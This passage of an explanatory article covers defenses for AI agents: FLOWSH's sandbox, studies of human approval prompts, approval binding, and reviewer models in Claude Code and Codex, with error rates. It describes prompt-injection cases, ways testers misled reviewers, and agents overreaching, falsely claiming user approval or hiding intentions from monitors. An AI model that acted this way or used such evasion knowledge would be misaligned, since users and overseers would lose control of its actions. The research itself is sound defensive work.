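Like Caper, FLOWSH can't undo anything that has left the sandbox. It checks even requests that only fetch a page, because the page's address can contain confidential data. The user approves or rejects all of a command's file changes together. If a command renames a file and updates a settings file to match, accepting only one change would leave the settings pointing to a file that doesn't exist.

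In one FLOWSH example, a user asks the agent to find papers on a topic and compare them with a confidential project. A downloaded paper contains instructions to install a program that would overwrite protected files and send the project document to an attacker. FLOWSH lets the agent search, download and read without interruption. It prompts the user only when the agent tries to install and run the program, and shows which protected files and confidential data are at risk.

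#### Fewer approvals, and some lost work

Kim and colleagues tested FLOWSH with GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 everyday work tasks, such as scheduling meetings from email, and on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of tasks done through the shell. They ran every task three times with each defense. A defense had to request approval for any call it couldn't guarantee was safe. A simulated approver rejected calls that an attack had influenced and approved all others.

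| Defense | Everyday tasks completed | Approvals per completed task | Terminal-Bench tasks completed | Approvals per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lax sandbox, which allows everything | 96.1% | 6.7 | 77.5% | 9.7 |
| Standard sandbox, based on Claude Code's settings | 76.5% | 5.7 | 64.4% | 10.0 |
| Strict sandbox, with read-only files | 47.1% | 0 | 1.9% | 0 |
| Simple labels, with approval for every command | 60.8% | 1.8 | 67.8% | 9.4 |
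| FLOWSH | 88.2% | 1.2 | 67.8% | 0.4 |

FLOWSH cut approvals per completed task by a factor of 5.8 on the everyday tasks and 22.5 on Terminal-Bench compared with the lax sandbox, but its completion rates were 7.9 and 9.7 percentage points lower, respectively. The lax sandbox is an easy baseline to beat on approvals because it guarantees nothing, so nearly every consequential call needed approval. On the everyday tasks, simple labels required only about 1.6 times as many approvals as FLOWSH, but far fewer tasks were completed.

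FLOWSH fails some tasks because it shuts down everything a command started as soon as the command ends. Of its 86 failed Terminal-Bench runs, 21 needed a program to keep running in the background.

The researchers built 19 attacks from the everyday tasks and assumed that once the attacker's text reached the model, the attacker controlled everything it wrote. In 39 of the 45 runs where this happened, FLOWSH's first approval request was for the attack itself, so a real approver would not have clicked through harmless requests beforehand. Kim and colleagues didn't test whether real people would make the right decision, and their simulated approver never made a mistake.

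They also ran FLOWSH with nobody available to approve anything. None of 40 attacks succeeded, compared with all 51 under the lax sandbox and 3 of 39 under the standard one. But FLOWSH's completion rate fell to 58.8% on the everyday tasks and 61.8% on Terminal-Bench. The everyday tasks show where the losses came from:

| Data the task needed | Runs completed without approvals |
|---|---|
| Trusted only | 18 of 18 |
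| Untrusted, but all public | 6 of 6 |
| Some untrusted and some confidential | 6 of 27 |

The test's rules allowed a network request if the command had used only trusted data or if the destination was allowed to read everything the command had used. The only tasks that regularly fail both conditions are those that mix untrusted and confidential data. An assistant that reads strangers' emails and the company's files routinely does such tasks, so a person would still need to approve its requests.

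FLOWSH also slows the agent down. Each shell call took between 0.4 and 1 second, compared with less than 0.1 seconds in the lax sandbox. Whole tasks took 17% to 34% longer.

### Wrong labels and trusted mistakes

A wrong label can defeat the checks without causing any error. Kim and colleagues' test configuration marked the public repositories that programmers download software packages from as trusted, so if a user asked for a package that an attacker had tampered with, FLOWSH would treat it as trusted. Similarly, if a colleague's mailbox is marked as trusted, messages sent by someone who stole the password would be trusted too.

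Labeling everything a company owns is a large job. *APPA* (2026) lets a company start with some of its tools unlabeled, but the guarantees cover only the labels already in place.

CaMeL and FIDES treat the user's own message as trusted. Tallam and Miller point out that an attacker can exploit this by persuading the user, for instance through a phishing email, to give the agent a carefully written request. The agent would then treat the attacker's instructions as the user's own.

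Labels also do little to prevent overreach. No outsider had influenced the agent that deleted PocketOS's database, so the deletion would probably have counted as a trusted action. Kim and colleagues note that FLOWSH can drop the exception that lets trusted commands send confidential data anywhere, which would catch some of the model's own mistakes. Ordinary work would then need more approvals.

### Influence that leaves no copied text

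Data can leak without appearing in any message. Suppose an agent reads a confidential number and then fetches a public web page that many times. Each request looks harmless, but the website's owner can learn the number by counting them. Timing and error messages can also leak information.

Costa and colleagues prove only that their design can block direct flows, in which the data itself reaches someone who shouldn't have it. Blocking every indirect flow would require forbidding almost any outwardly visible action after the agent has read something confidential. Tallam and Miller suggest narrower measures, such as limiting how many times a loop can run when that number depends on a secret, or combining repeated requests into one.

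An attacker can also target the person who reads the agent's answer. If an email causes the model without tools to write a false summary, the plan still runs as the user intended, and the gate has no forbidden action to block. But the finance manager might read in the summary that Northfield has confirmed its new account by phone, and make the payment herself. The company can reduce this risk by showing the label next to the summary, so she knows that its contents came from an outside email.

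### Tasks that depend on outside instructions

Some tasks require the agent to do what an outside document says. Many of FIDES's failures on AgentDojo's banking tasks occurred when a user asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, and the gate blocked the resulting payment because the file was untrusted. Costa and colleagues count blocking these payments as correct. They classify 44% of the banking tasks, but only 5% of the office tasks, as ones where the right steps depend on what the agent finds along the way.

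A company can sometimes redesign such a task so that less depends on the outside document, for example by taking the account number from the supplier list. This doesn't work when a supplier changes banks, because the new number has to come from outside. Its label will be the same whether the email came from the supplier or from a thief, so someone has to call the supplier to check.

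## Asking a person for approval

When the gate holds the payment to Northfield's new account, the finance manager decides whether it goes through. The company keeps its money if she calls the supplier, but loses it if she sees a familiar name and clicks "approve". Researchers published several studies in 2026 on how people answer such requests.

### An experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic ran the largest of these studies before it made auto mode, which uses a reviewer model, the default in Claude Code. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behavior the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen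 changed, so the dangerous command could not run. Anthropic gave the same commands to the reviewer model.

The testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the reviewer model blocked 89%. Anthropic's totals imply this breakdown:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer model blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Reviewer model allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

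Asking a tester about everything the reviewer model allowed would have stopped only six more commands, raising the detection rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Testers also got worse as sessions went on. Their refusal rate for dangerous commands fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more other prompts, while the reviewer model's rate stayed flat.

The testers didn't know that a dangerous command was coming, so the experiment measured the attention they gave to ordinary prompts. They would have been more careful if they had been told the experiment's purpose.

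The testers had no stake in the code, so they may have read less closely than someone protecting their own database. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline compares different people at different points in a session. The published results cover only dangerous commands. They don't show how often the testers or the reviewer model refused harmless ones, and a gate that refused everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic makes the reviewer model and published the results to support the new default.

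Some evidence from real work is consistent with this. Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using accounts that had agreed to this use of their data, and had a model grade the harm in each session. It found a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. These users had something to lose, but they had chosen their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing different work.

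### Approval rates and the rules people write

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's prompts, but most commands are safe, so a careful reader might approve just as many. Judging whether users are careless also requires knowing how they respond when a command is dangerous, which the experiment measured.

The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, which suggests that they read them. A plan describes a whole approach in ordinary language, and it arrives when the user is already thinking about what they want. The figure doesn't show that users are good at spotting danger, because they may reject a plan when they would prefer a different design.

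By June 2026, nearly half of command-line users had written rules to stop approval prompts from appearing, and almost all of these users had written a very broad rule. About 5% of all active users allowed every shell command. Another 43% allowed anything run through a programming language such as Python, which Anthropic considers essentially the same as allowing every command, since a script can do almost anything. The share of users with such rules was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. 62% of users had at some point either switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.

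An approval prompt can lead users to accept a rule that is too broad. Zhong and colleagues reproduce a prompt that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, showed after a user asked it to replace one word in one file. The prompt displayed a dense script and included an option to stop asking about the editing command inside it. That command can edit other files too, so a user who accepts the option to finish a small task grants a much wider permission, which may still apply long after they have forgotten it.

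Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, studied how software practitioners make these decisions. They interviewed 18 people between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. A third of those 107 said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that reading every request defeats the purpose of a fast tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". Salerno and colleagues therefore warn designers not to treat repeated approval as a preference. Someone who keeps clicking "allow" may only be tired or in a hurry, so software that learns from those clicks could wrongly grant the agent standing permission.

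### What people read and what prompts leave out

In the survey, 47.7% of respondents said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. Some said they look only for certain details, such as the file name (31.8%) or the command or title (25.2%). The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, and the experiment with the testers suggests that people overstate how carefully they read requests.

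About three quarters of respondents said they check requests more carefully when an agent wants to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected. The dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment should have prompted that extra care, but people have to read a request to notice that it is unexpected.

Careful reading doesn't always help either. In Zhong and colleagues' study of 290 reports of agents misusing files, problems with user review contributed to 105. Most of these involved automatic approval, but in 31 the user had too little information, because the prompts showed the command and not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a project's setup script looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever the script contains.

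Practitioners in the interviews also wanted to know whether they could undo an action. One relied on backups and version control to recover from mistakes, and preferred to handle any necessary deletions personally. Current prompts tend to treat all deletions alike, so Salerno and colleagues recommend that each prompt state whether the user can reverse the action and how.

### Letting people write the rules in advance

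If people judge badly in the middle of a task, they might do better by setting rules beforehand. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the user's goals and 7 went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading the user's private messages.

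One group approved or refused each action. In the second group, a reviewer model allowed eight actions and asked the person about the other ten. The third group began by setting a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information.

| Who decides | People | Overreach blocked | Prompts per person | Average time spent |
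|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person, for every action | 34 | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| A reviewer model, which asks about some actions | 44 | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| The person's own rules | 35 | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

The people with their own rules blocked the least overreach. After adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than the people who decided every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The difference from the reviewer-model group was no longer statistically reliable once Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The rules reduced the number of prompts, but the time saved was too small to distinguish from chance.

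The main reason is that people chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the task. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, people approved 133 and "allow" rules let through the other 15. In 56 cases, someone had said before the task that the assistant should never take an action, but then chose an "ask" rule that covered it. They approved 24 of those actions when the prompt appeared.

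Every action involving private information in this test was overreach, so choosing "never" would not have blocked any legitimate action. But 23 of the 35 people chose "ask" and only 10 chose "never". They could not have known in advance that every such action would be overreach, so it was reasonable to keep the option of approving one.

In the reviewer-model group, the model correctly sent all seven overreaching actions to the person, but people still approved 46.1% of them. Detecting a doubtful action helps less when people tend to accept the approval prompt that follows.

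Not all the actions counted as overreach were harmful. One of the seven was adding $12 travel insurance, and a user who agrees to that has arguably authorized it. No real money or messages were at risk, and sessions took about 11 minutes. Yan recruited part of the third group later, without random assignment, though the result was similar when those people were excluded. The study doesn't show why people who had written rules approved more at the prompt.

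Yan concludes that "ask" only postpones the decision, so it isn't a neutral compromise between the other two choices. An interface could show examples of the prompts that an "ask" rule would produce. After several approvals for the same recipient, it could suggest a rule for that recipient alone and have the user confirm it. That would avoid silently learning from approvals the user clicked when tired.

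### Showing what an action would complete

Better information in the approval prompt can also help. Hossain and colleagues tested this with requests like the one described earlier, in which an agent asks to email an approved auditor a report that secretly contains prohibited invoice rows. Each of 80 unpaid volunteers saw one of four prompt designs and decided whether to approve 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

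| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's original restriction and a log of every step | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organized around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

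The last design quotes the user's restriction word for word. It then states the action's consequence in plain terms, which here is that an attachment made from raw invoice rows would go to the auditor. It doesn't call the action a violation, so the person still has to compare the consequence with the restriction. Each statement links to the recorded steps behind it, and the design marks any gaps in the record. All of this comes from a separate monitor, not from the agent's account of its own work.

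Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts at all. Organizing the facts added an estimated 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but the plausible range runs from a 19.7-point improvement to a 3.8-point deterioration. With 20 people per design, the study was too small to settle whether organizing them helps. People approved 7 of 30 violations that depended on a chain of several steps, whether they saw the log or the organized version. A confidently worded summary can also be wrong, and Hossain and colleagues didn't test whether people would notice.

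People in this study refused 45% of unsafe requests even with the most basic prompt, compared with 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment. The studies differ in many ways, notably in how common unsafe requests were. Half the requests in this study were unsafe, whereas Anthropic's testers met one dangerous command among many routine ones. Hossain and colleagues expect habit to become the main problem when unsafe requests are rare, as they are in real work.

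This is a strong reason to ask rarely. At 33 seconds each, the finance manager would need 28 minutes to decide carefully on all fifty calls in the office assistant's weekly invoice run. She would need less than two minutes for three calls, and she would have a reason to look at each one.

Software can take over many of the other decisions. In a separate test without people, Hossain and colleagues used their monitor as a gate for two agents, with 120 malicious runs each. With the gate, unauthorized actions took effect in 6 runs instead of 52 for one agent, and in 7 instead of 58 for the other. Each agent also completed four fewer of its 120 harmless runs. The gate blocked any action whose history was incomplete. The researchers suggest sending those cases to a person instead, with a note of what is missing.

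### Designing the request

Taken together, these results suggest a procedure for building an approval step:

1. Use fixed rules for whatever the company can decide in advance, and ask only about the rest.
2. Ask about a whole plan or batch where possible, before the agent has started on the details.
3. Take the facts in the prompt from the call and the system's own records, never from the agent's description.
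4. Show what will change, who will receive something, where the key information came from and whether anyone can undo the action.
5. Put the user's original request, with any restriction, next to the proposed action.
6. Offer answers that are specific about what the person is allowing or refusing.

For the payment to Northfield Paper, the finance manager might see this:

```
Pay £1,840 to an account this company has never used?

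Recipient      Northfield Paper
New account    EXAMPLE-2291
Usual account  EXAMPLE-1107
Source         Email from outside the company, today 08:52
Your request   "Pay this week's invoices"
If it's wrong  The bank may not be able to recover the money

[ Pay once ]  [ Don't pay ]  [ Block Northfield until I lift it ]
```

The approval screen doesn't require her to understand the tool call. It shows the two account numbers and the source directly, rather than behind a link, because they are the reasons for stopping.

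Asking for approval of a plan works well when the plan includes the details that matter. The manager can check a whole batch of payments at once if the plan lists the five suppliers, amounts and account numbers, but not if it is just "Pay the outstanding invoices". The gate should then allow only the payments on that list. A sixth payment or a changed amount needs a new approval.

A single check at the end may come too late. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment in which 48 people preferred to confirm intermediate steps, because an early mistake can affect every later step. A final review is more practical when the harness can hold changes back, as YoloFS does with files, because the user can still reject the result.

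Refusals need as much care as approvals. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues about refusing several of Codex's requests while debugging. The agent eventually stopped asking but kept working, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the refusals. "Don't pay" could mean that this account number is wrong, in which case the assistant may reasonably look for the correct one. It could also mean that Northfield should get no money at all, in which case the harness should block every way of paying it, which is what the third button is for.

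### Tying an approval to one exact operation

The manager approves what she sees on the screen, but the harness runs the call a little later, and the agent might change an argument or send the call twice in between. Online banking has long had a similar problem. OWASP's *Transaction Authorization Cheat Sheet*, a guide from a software security nonprofit, recommends the principle "What You See Is What You Sign". It also recommends a separate authorization for each transaction, so that nobody can reuse one code for several payments.

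Das (2026), in *tool_use Is Not invoke()*, applies similar ideas to agents' tool calls. This is an Internet-Draft, a working document that individuals can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, and it isn't a standard. Simplified a little, the method works like this:

1. The harness waits until the model has finished writing the call, then puts the arguments into a standard form.
2. It computes a digest, a short code derived from those arguments. Changing one digit of the account number would produce a different digest.
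3. When someone approves the call, the gate stores an approval containing the digest, the tool, the destination and an expiry time.
4. Just before the call runs, the gate computes the digest again from the actual arguments. It refuses if the digests differ, or if the approval is missing, expired, already used or meant for another destination.
5. The gate marks the approval as used, and only then runs the call.

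The standard form matters because the same arguments can appear in a different order or with different spacing. Marking the approval as used before the payment also matters, because two copies of the call arriving together could otherwise both pass.

A model can also request several calls at once, and each needs its own check. Permission to search for a supplier must not carry over to a payment in the same message. If an agent operates a website through the screen, Das's digest covers the values actually in the form, because the agent's description of a click could be wrong.

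Failed calls also need a rule. If the bank's reply never arrives, the harness can't determine whether the money moved, and trying again could pay the supplier twice. *Agenra*, a policy language for agents (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026), treats an approval as used up even when the call fails. To try again, the agent has to obtain a new approval, which gives someone a chance to check the account first.

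Agenra is also stricter than a digest because it ties an approval to one stored item, such as the summary the user reviewed. If the agent produces a second summary with identical wording, the old approval doesn't cover it. This may cause an unnecessary approval prompt, but it keeps the approval attached to the item whose origin the system has recorded.

Someone outside the company may later want proof that a person approved the payment. *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), another Internet-Draft, describes a signature by the approving person that covers the exact action and can be used outside the system that ran the agent.

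### When the approved command does something else

A digest guarantees that a call's arguments haven't changed, but not what will happen when the call runs. *Approval Laundering* (Wang, 2026) tested this difference in Claude Code without an attacker. The user had approved a command that saves a version of a project. In 9 of 20 runs, the agent ran exactly that command, but the project's settings automatically added a changed file, so the saved version also included an unrelated edit that the user hadn't meant to save.

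Wang also built a signed approval that covers the agent, the session, the arguments and an expiry time. In tests, it stopped approvals from carrying over to a different agent or session, but it made no significant difference to the unwanted edits, because every detail of the approved command was correct. Wang set up the project to expose this weakness, so the 45% rate doesn't predict how often it happens in practice.

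Binding therefore works better for some tools than for others. The arguments of a payment contain almost everything that matters: the recipient, the amount and the source account. The text of a shell command may reveal very little about its effects, so it is safer to run commands where their changes can be held back, as FLOWSH does, and ask the user to approve those changes.

A short expiry time reduces the risk that circumstances change between the approval and the payment. The gate should still apply the company's other rules when the payment runs, because an approval for one held call shouldn't override a rule that forbids such calls outright.

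### Why people should still decide some things

Anthropic still advises people to review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the live systems that customers depend on), even though people missed 86% of dangerous commands in an experiment. It says auto mode reduces risk for most users but doesn't eliminate it. The reviewer model let through 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and a company could lose its database because of one such mistake.

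This advice conflicts with the experiment less than it seems to. The experiment measured testers clicking through dozens of routine prompts, which is very different from an engineer reviewing one planned change to a live database. Hossain and colleagues' results suggest that people can do much better when the prompt gives them the relevant facts, although nobody has yet run that comparison with rare dangers and experienced staff reviewing their own systems.

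People can also know or find out things that aren't in any record. The finance manager can call Northfield to check the new account, which a reviewer model reading the same emails and files can't do. She may also know that the owner is in a dispute with the supplier and wants to delay the payment. In some settings, the law also requires human oversight.

An "approve" button may make it too easy to allow the most dangerous actions. In auto mode, the reviewer model should never approve certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service. A user who wants to take one of these actions has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Some practitioners interviewed by Salerno and colleagues already handle deletions and system settings this way.

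The company could do the same with unusually large payments. The assistant would prepare the paperwork, and the finance manager would enter the payment on the bank's website herself. Entering it herself helps only if she takes the account number from her own records, not from the assistant's summary.

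## Having a second model review the action

The finance manager can carefully review three payments a week, but not fifty tool calls. Fixed rules can decide many of the remaining calls. Whether to allow some of them depends on what the user meant, which a reviewer model can judge without interrupting anyone. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex both offer a reviewer model, and both companies have published error rates.

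### How Claude Code's auto mode works

As Anthropic described it in March 2026, auto mode checks both what the agent reads and what it does. Suppose a programmer asks Claude Code to fix a failing test, and the agent decides to delete a folder along the way:

1. Whenever a tool returns something, such as a web page or a command's output, a scanner looks for text that resembles an attempt to redirect the agent. If it finds any, it adds a warning that the content is suspect and that the agent should keep to the user's request. The agent still receives the content.
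2. The agent requests the deletion. Fixed rules settle many calls at this point, but this one is a shell command that no rule covers, so it goes to the reviewer model.
3. The reviewer model gives a one-word answer on whether to block the command. Its instructions tell it to block when in doubt. If it answers "no", the command runs.
4. If it answers "yes", the same model looks at the same material again, this time with instructions to reason carefully before deciding.
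5. If it still decides to block, the harness refuses the call and tells the agent why.

Most actions pass the fast filter, so the slower check adds little processing overall. The slower check also uses the same instructions as the filter except for the last one, so the system can reuse nearly all of the filter's processing.

The reviewer model compares an action with a list of block rules, then with a list of exceptions, then with what the user asked for. It is instructed to judge what a command would really do. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the reviewer should evaluate the script's contents.

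Anthropic's current configuration guide separates hard blocks, which a user's request can't lift, from soft blocks, which the user can lift by describing the exact action. For example, telling the agent to "force-push this branch" authorizes it to overwrite the branch's shared history, but telling it to "clean up the repo" does not.

A reviewer like this could handle the instruction that the office assistant's fixed rules couldn't: "Don't pay Northfield until the missing boxes arrive." It would read Monday's message alongside Friday's payment request and stop the payment. Anthropic says that in auto mode, only a later message from the user lifts such a limit, so the agent can't lift it by deciding that the boxes have arrived.

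### What the reviewer doesn't see

Claude Code gives its reviewer the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's tool calls, except for simple lookups. It removes all of the agent's prose and all tool output.

The agent's prose could mislead the reviewer. For example, the agent might falsely claim that the user approved a step earlier, or that it created the files it wants to delete. Tool results can contain prompt injections. If an agent reads instructions in a file to post the company's passwords to a website and tries to follow them, the reviewer can tell without seeing the file that the user never asked for this.

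Anthropic also tried giving the reviewer other combinations of inputs. When the reviewer received the agent's prose and the tool results as well, it did worse on real cases of overreach, possibly because the agent's framing influenced it. When it received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

A reviewer that doesn't see what the agent has read can't tell where the details of an action came from. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job abc123, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent got that ID from a list of the user's jobs or made it up. Similarly, a reviewer for the office assistant would see Northfield's new account number but not the email it came from. It might notice that the user never mentioned the number, but it couldn't tell that a stranger had supplied it.

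Anthropic has since given the reviewer some of these facts through ordinary software. When a command could discard unsaved work, Claude Code first checks whether there is any and passes the result to the reviewer. Developers can also attach a note for the reviewer to a tool's result. A company that labels its data could use such a note to tell the reviewer that an account number came from an outside email.

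### Error rates at each stage

Anthropic's March results cover three sets of actions. The 10,000 ordinary tool calls came from its employees' work. The 52 overreaching actions came from real sessions in which an employee refused them or someone flagged them afterwards. Anthropic generated the 1,000 data-leak attempts for the test.

| Test set | Error | Fast filter alone | Filter and reasoned check |
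|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary calls | Harmless call blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overreaching actions | Dangerous action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic data leaks | Dangerous action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The reasoned check reviews only actions that the fast filter has flagged, so it can release those actions but can't block others. It therefore reduces false blocks and increases misses. On the ordinary calls, it cut blocks from about 850 to about 40. On the overreaching actions, it released about five that the filter had stopped. Whether the tradeoff is a good one depends on how rare dangerous actions are.

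Because the 17% figure comes from only 52 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The set also contains only actions that somebody noticed, so it may leave out the subtlest ones.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but interpreted the user's consent too broadly. For example, one user said "Clean up the PR" (a proposed change to shared code), and the reviewer took this as permission to overwrite the change's history. In other cases, it treated approval of one action as approval of a similar one. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

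The office assistant's reviewer could make the same mistake with "Sort out the Northfield invoice". The user has clearly asked for the invoice to be dealt with, but hasn't agreed to send money to an account the company has never used. Under Anthropic's current rules, a user who writes "you can force-push" has not lifted the block, because the message doesn't name the branch, and even a specific approval normally covers only one action. The reviewer still has to apply these rules correctly, which is the step where it went wrong before.

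Anthropic calls auto mode a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise switch off all checks, but "arguably a regression" for anyone who reviews every action carefully. A later Anthropic experiment with 1,053 testers suggests that few people review actions that carefully.

### Codex's Auto-review

OpenAI released its own reviewer, Auto-review, in April 2026. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) explains why the reviewer is a separate agent. The main agent's task is to finish the user's work, so it may treat an approval requirement as an obstacle. The reviewer only has to decide whether an action should run.

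Codex works in a sandbox, and Auto-review considers only requests to go beyond it, for example to connect to the internet or edit files elsewhere on the computer. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use:

- 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, with no review.
- 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and refused 7.
- After four of the refusals, the agent found a safer way to continue. After the other three, it stopped and asked the user.

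With manual approval, all 720 requests would have interrupted someone. The proportions depend on the work and on how strict the company makes the sandbox.

According to OpenAI's documentation, its reviewer, by contrast, receives relevant tool outputs and the agent's visible messages, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also run read-only checks to fill in missing context, but rarely does. This reviewer could find out where a job number came from, but hostile text in a tool's output can also reach it.

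Trębacz and colleagues report recall, the share of dangerous actions that the reviewer catches:

| Test | Recall |
|---|---|
| Synthetic overreach, such as unintended data transfers or irreversible operations | 90.3% |
| Synthetic prompt injections that try to run outside code, expose secrets or upload data | 99.3% |
| The hard version of MonitoringBench, where rejecting any action in a session counts as a catch | 96.1% |

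Auto-review's recall on prompt injection falls to 90.2% when the test includes destructive deletions and data tampering. The researchers say Auto-review mostly allowed these extra cases because they weren't serious enough to block, and that OpenAI's researchers often agreed. Auto-review approved 99.1% of real requests that users had approved.

The 90.3% for overreach isn't comparable to the 83% implied by Anthropic's miss rate, because OpenAI's cases were synthetic and Anthropic's came from real sessions.

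OpenAI's human and automated testers found ways to mislead Auto-review into approving commands. Trębacz and colleagues are fixing these problems but don't expect this kind of system ever to offer firm guarantees. They also warn against relying on it to stop a model that hides its intentions. Such a model could write a harmless-looking request or do damage inside the sandbox, where Auto-review doesn't check actions.

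### Tests that Anthropic arranged

Before making auto mode the default, Anthropic worked with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, on a two-week trial. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic, which then strengthened the reviewer, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository was public.

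Apollo tested the new version of the reviewer on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. It caught about half of those the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Across the shared and unseen attacks together, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement on unseen attacks is the more useful result because it suggests that Anthropic didn't just patch the examples it was given. But Anthropic's account gives no false-block rate for the trial, so the stronger reviewer may also block more legitimate work.

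Anthropic also commissioned another company, Trajectory Labs, to test prompt injection. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each, with attacks aimed at outcomes such as fraud or data theft.

| Agent and mode | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, with auto mode | 0% |
| Anthropic's latest models, with permission checks off | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, with Auto-review | 5.83% |
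| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, with full access | 19.03% |

The zero is due more to the Claude models than to auto mode, because the models resisted nearly every attack without it. Codex's results show more clearly what a reviewer adds. Auto-review stopped more than two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but 42 of 720 attempts still succeeded. These results date from July 2026, and Anthropic notes that OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review.

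In Anthropic's comparison of real sessions, serious unrequested harm occurred in 2.4% of flagged sessions under auto mode and 6.3% under manual approval, and auto mode also had the lower percentage at every other level of severity. These percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they don't measure how often harm occurs in ordinary use. The comparison is also limited because users chose their own mode and because it depends on which sessions Anthropic's safety systems flagged. If auto mode's blocks led the systems to flag more harmless sessions, for example, its percentage would fall even if the amount of harm stayed the same.

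### When nobody has stated the limit

The most critical evidence comes from university researchers. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the reviewers in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, a coding agent from Alibaba. They gave each agent 128 tasks, such as canceling jobs and deleting old files, from a benchmark whose requests are deliberately vague.

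In one task, a user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. Under the benchmark's answer key, the agent may delete only the user's own files, but the user doesn't say so. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's files, and the reviewer approved.

Overall, the reviewers approved 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 78 of 84 in Codex and 28 of 35 in Qwen Code. They also blocked between 10% and 37% of authorized actions. Statistically, none of the three clearly distinguished authorized from unauthorized actions.

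These figures look terrible, but 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke a rule that appeared nowhere in the request or in anything the tools had returned. The reviewers could not have known it. Yang and colleagues therefore added a sentence to each request that stated the limit, for example that the agent could delete only files in the development area that belonged to a particular user and project. They then had the reviewers judge the same actions again, with and without that sentence:

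| | Claude Code | Codex | Qwen Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-scope actions approved, original request | 67% | 92% | 80% |
| Out-of-scope actions approved, limit stated | 8% | 20–26% | 20% |
| Authorized actions blocked, original request | 42% | 10% | 29% |
| Authorized actions blocked, limit stated | 2% | 3% | 2% |

Adding one sentence that stated the limits reduced both kinds of error, which making the reviewer more or less cautious can't do. The sentence helped the agents even more. When they repeated all 128 tasks with the limits stated, they proposed no out-of-scope actions. The share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code and from 34% to 99% for Codex.

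The researchers took these sentences from the answer key, so each one was complete and correct. A real user will forget some limits and describe others badly. The high miss rates show that a reviewer may approve an unclear request when it would be better to ask, but they don't predict how often a reviewer fails in practice, because the benchmark contained far more ambiguity than most work does.

Some errors remained even with the limit stated. Codex's reviewer separately rates how well the user authorized an action and how risky the action is. In one run, it gave 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions a low authorization rating. Of those 76, it blocked all 46 that it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk, usually because the action was small or reversible. A company that wants a limit to hold even when little is at stake has to tell the reviewer so or enforce the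 limit in code.

### What a reviewer needs to see

Yang and colleagues also tested whether a reviewer should see tool outputs. They used the same review procedure with nine models and varied only the information provided. With the original requests, adding tool outputs didn't help, and the miss rate went from 58% to 62%. When the requests stated the limits, adding tool outputs cut the miss rate from 9% to 2%. Adding the current owner and status of each item lowered it to 1%.

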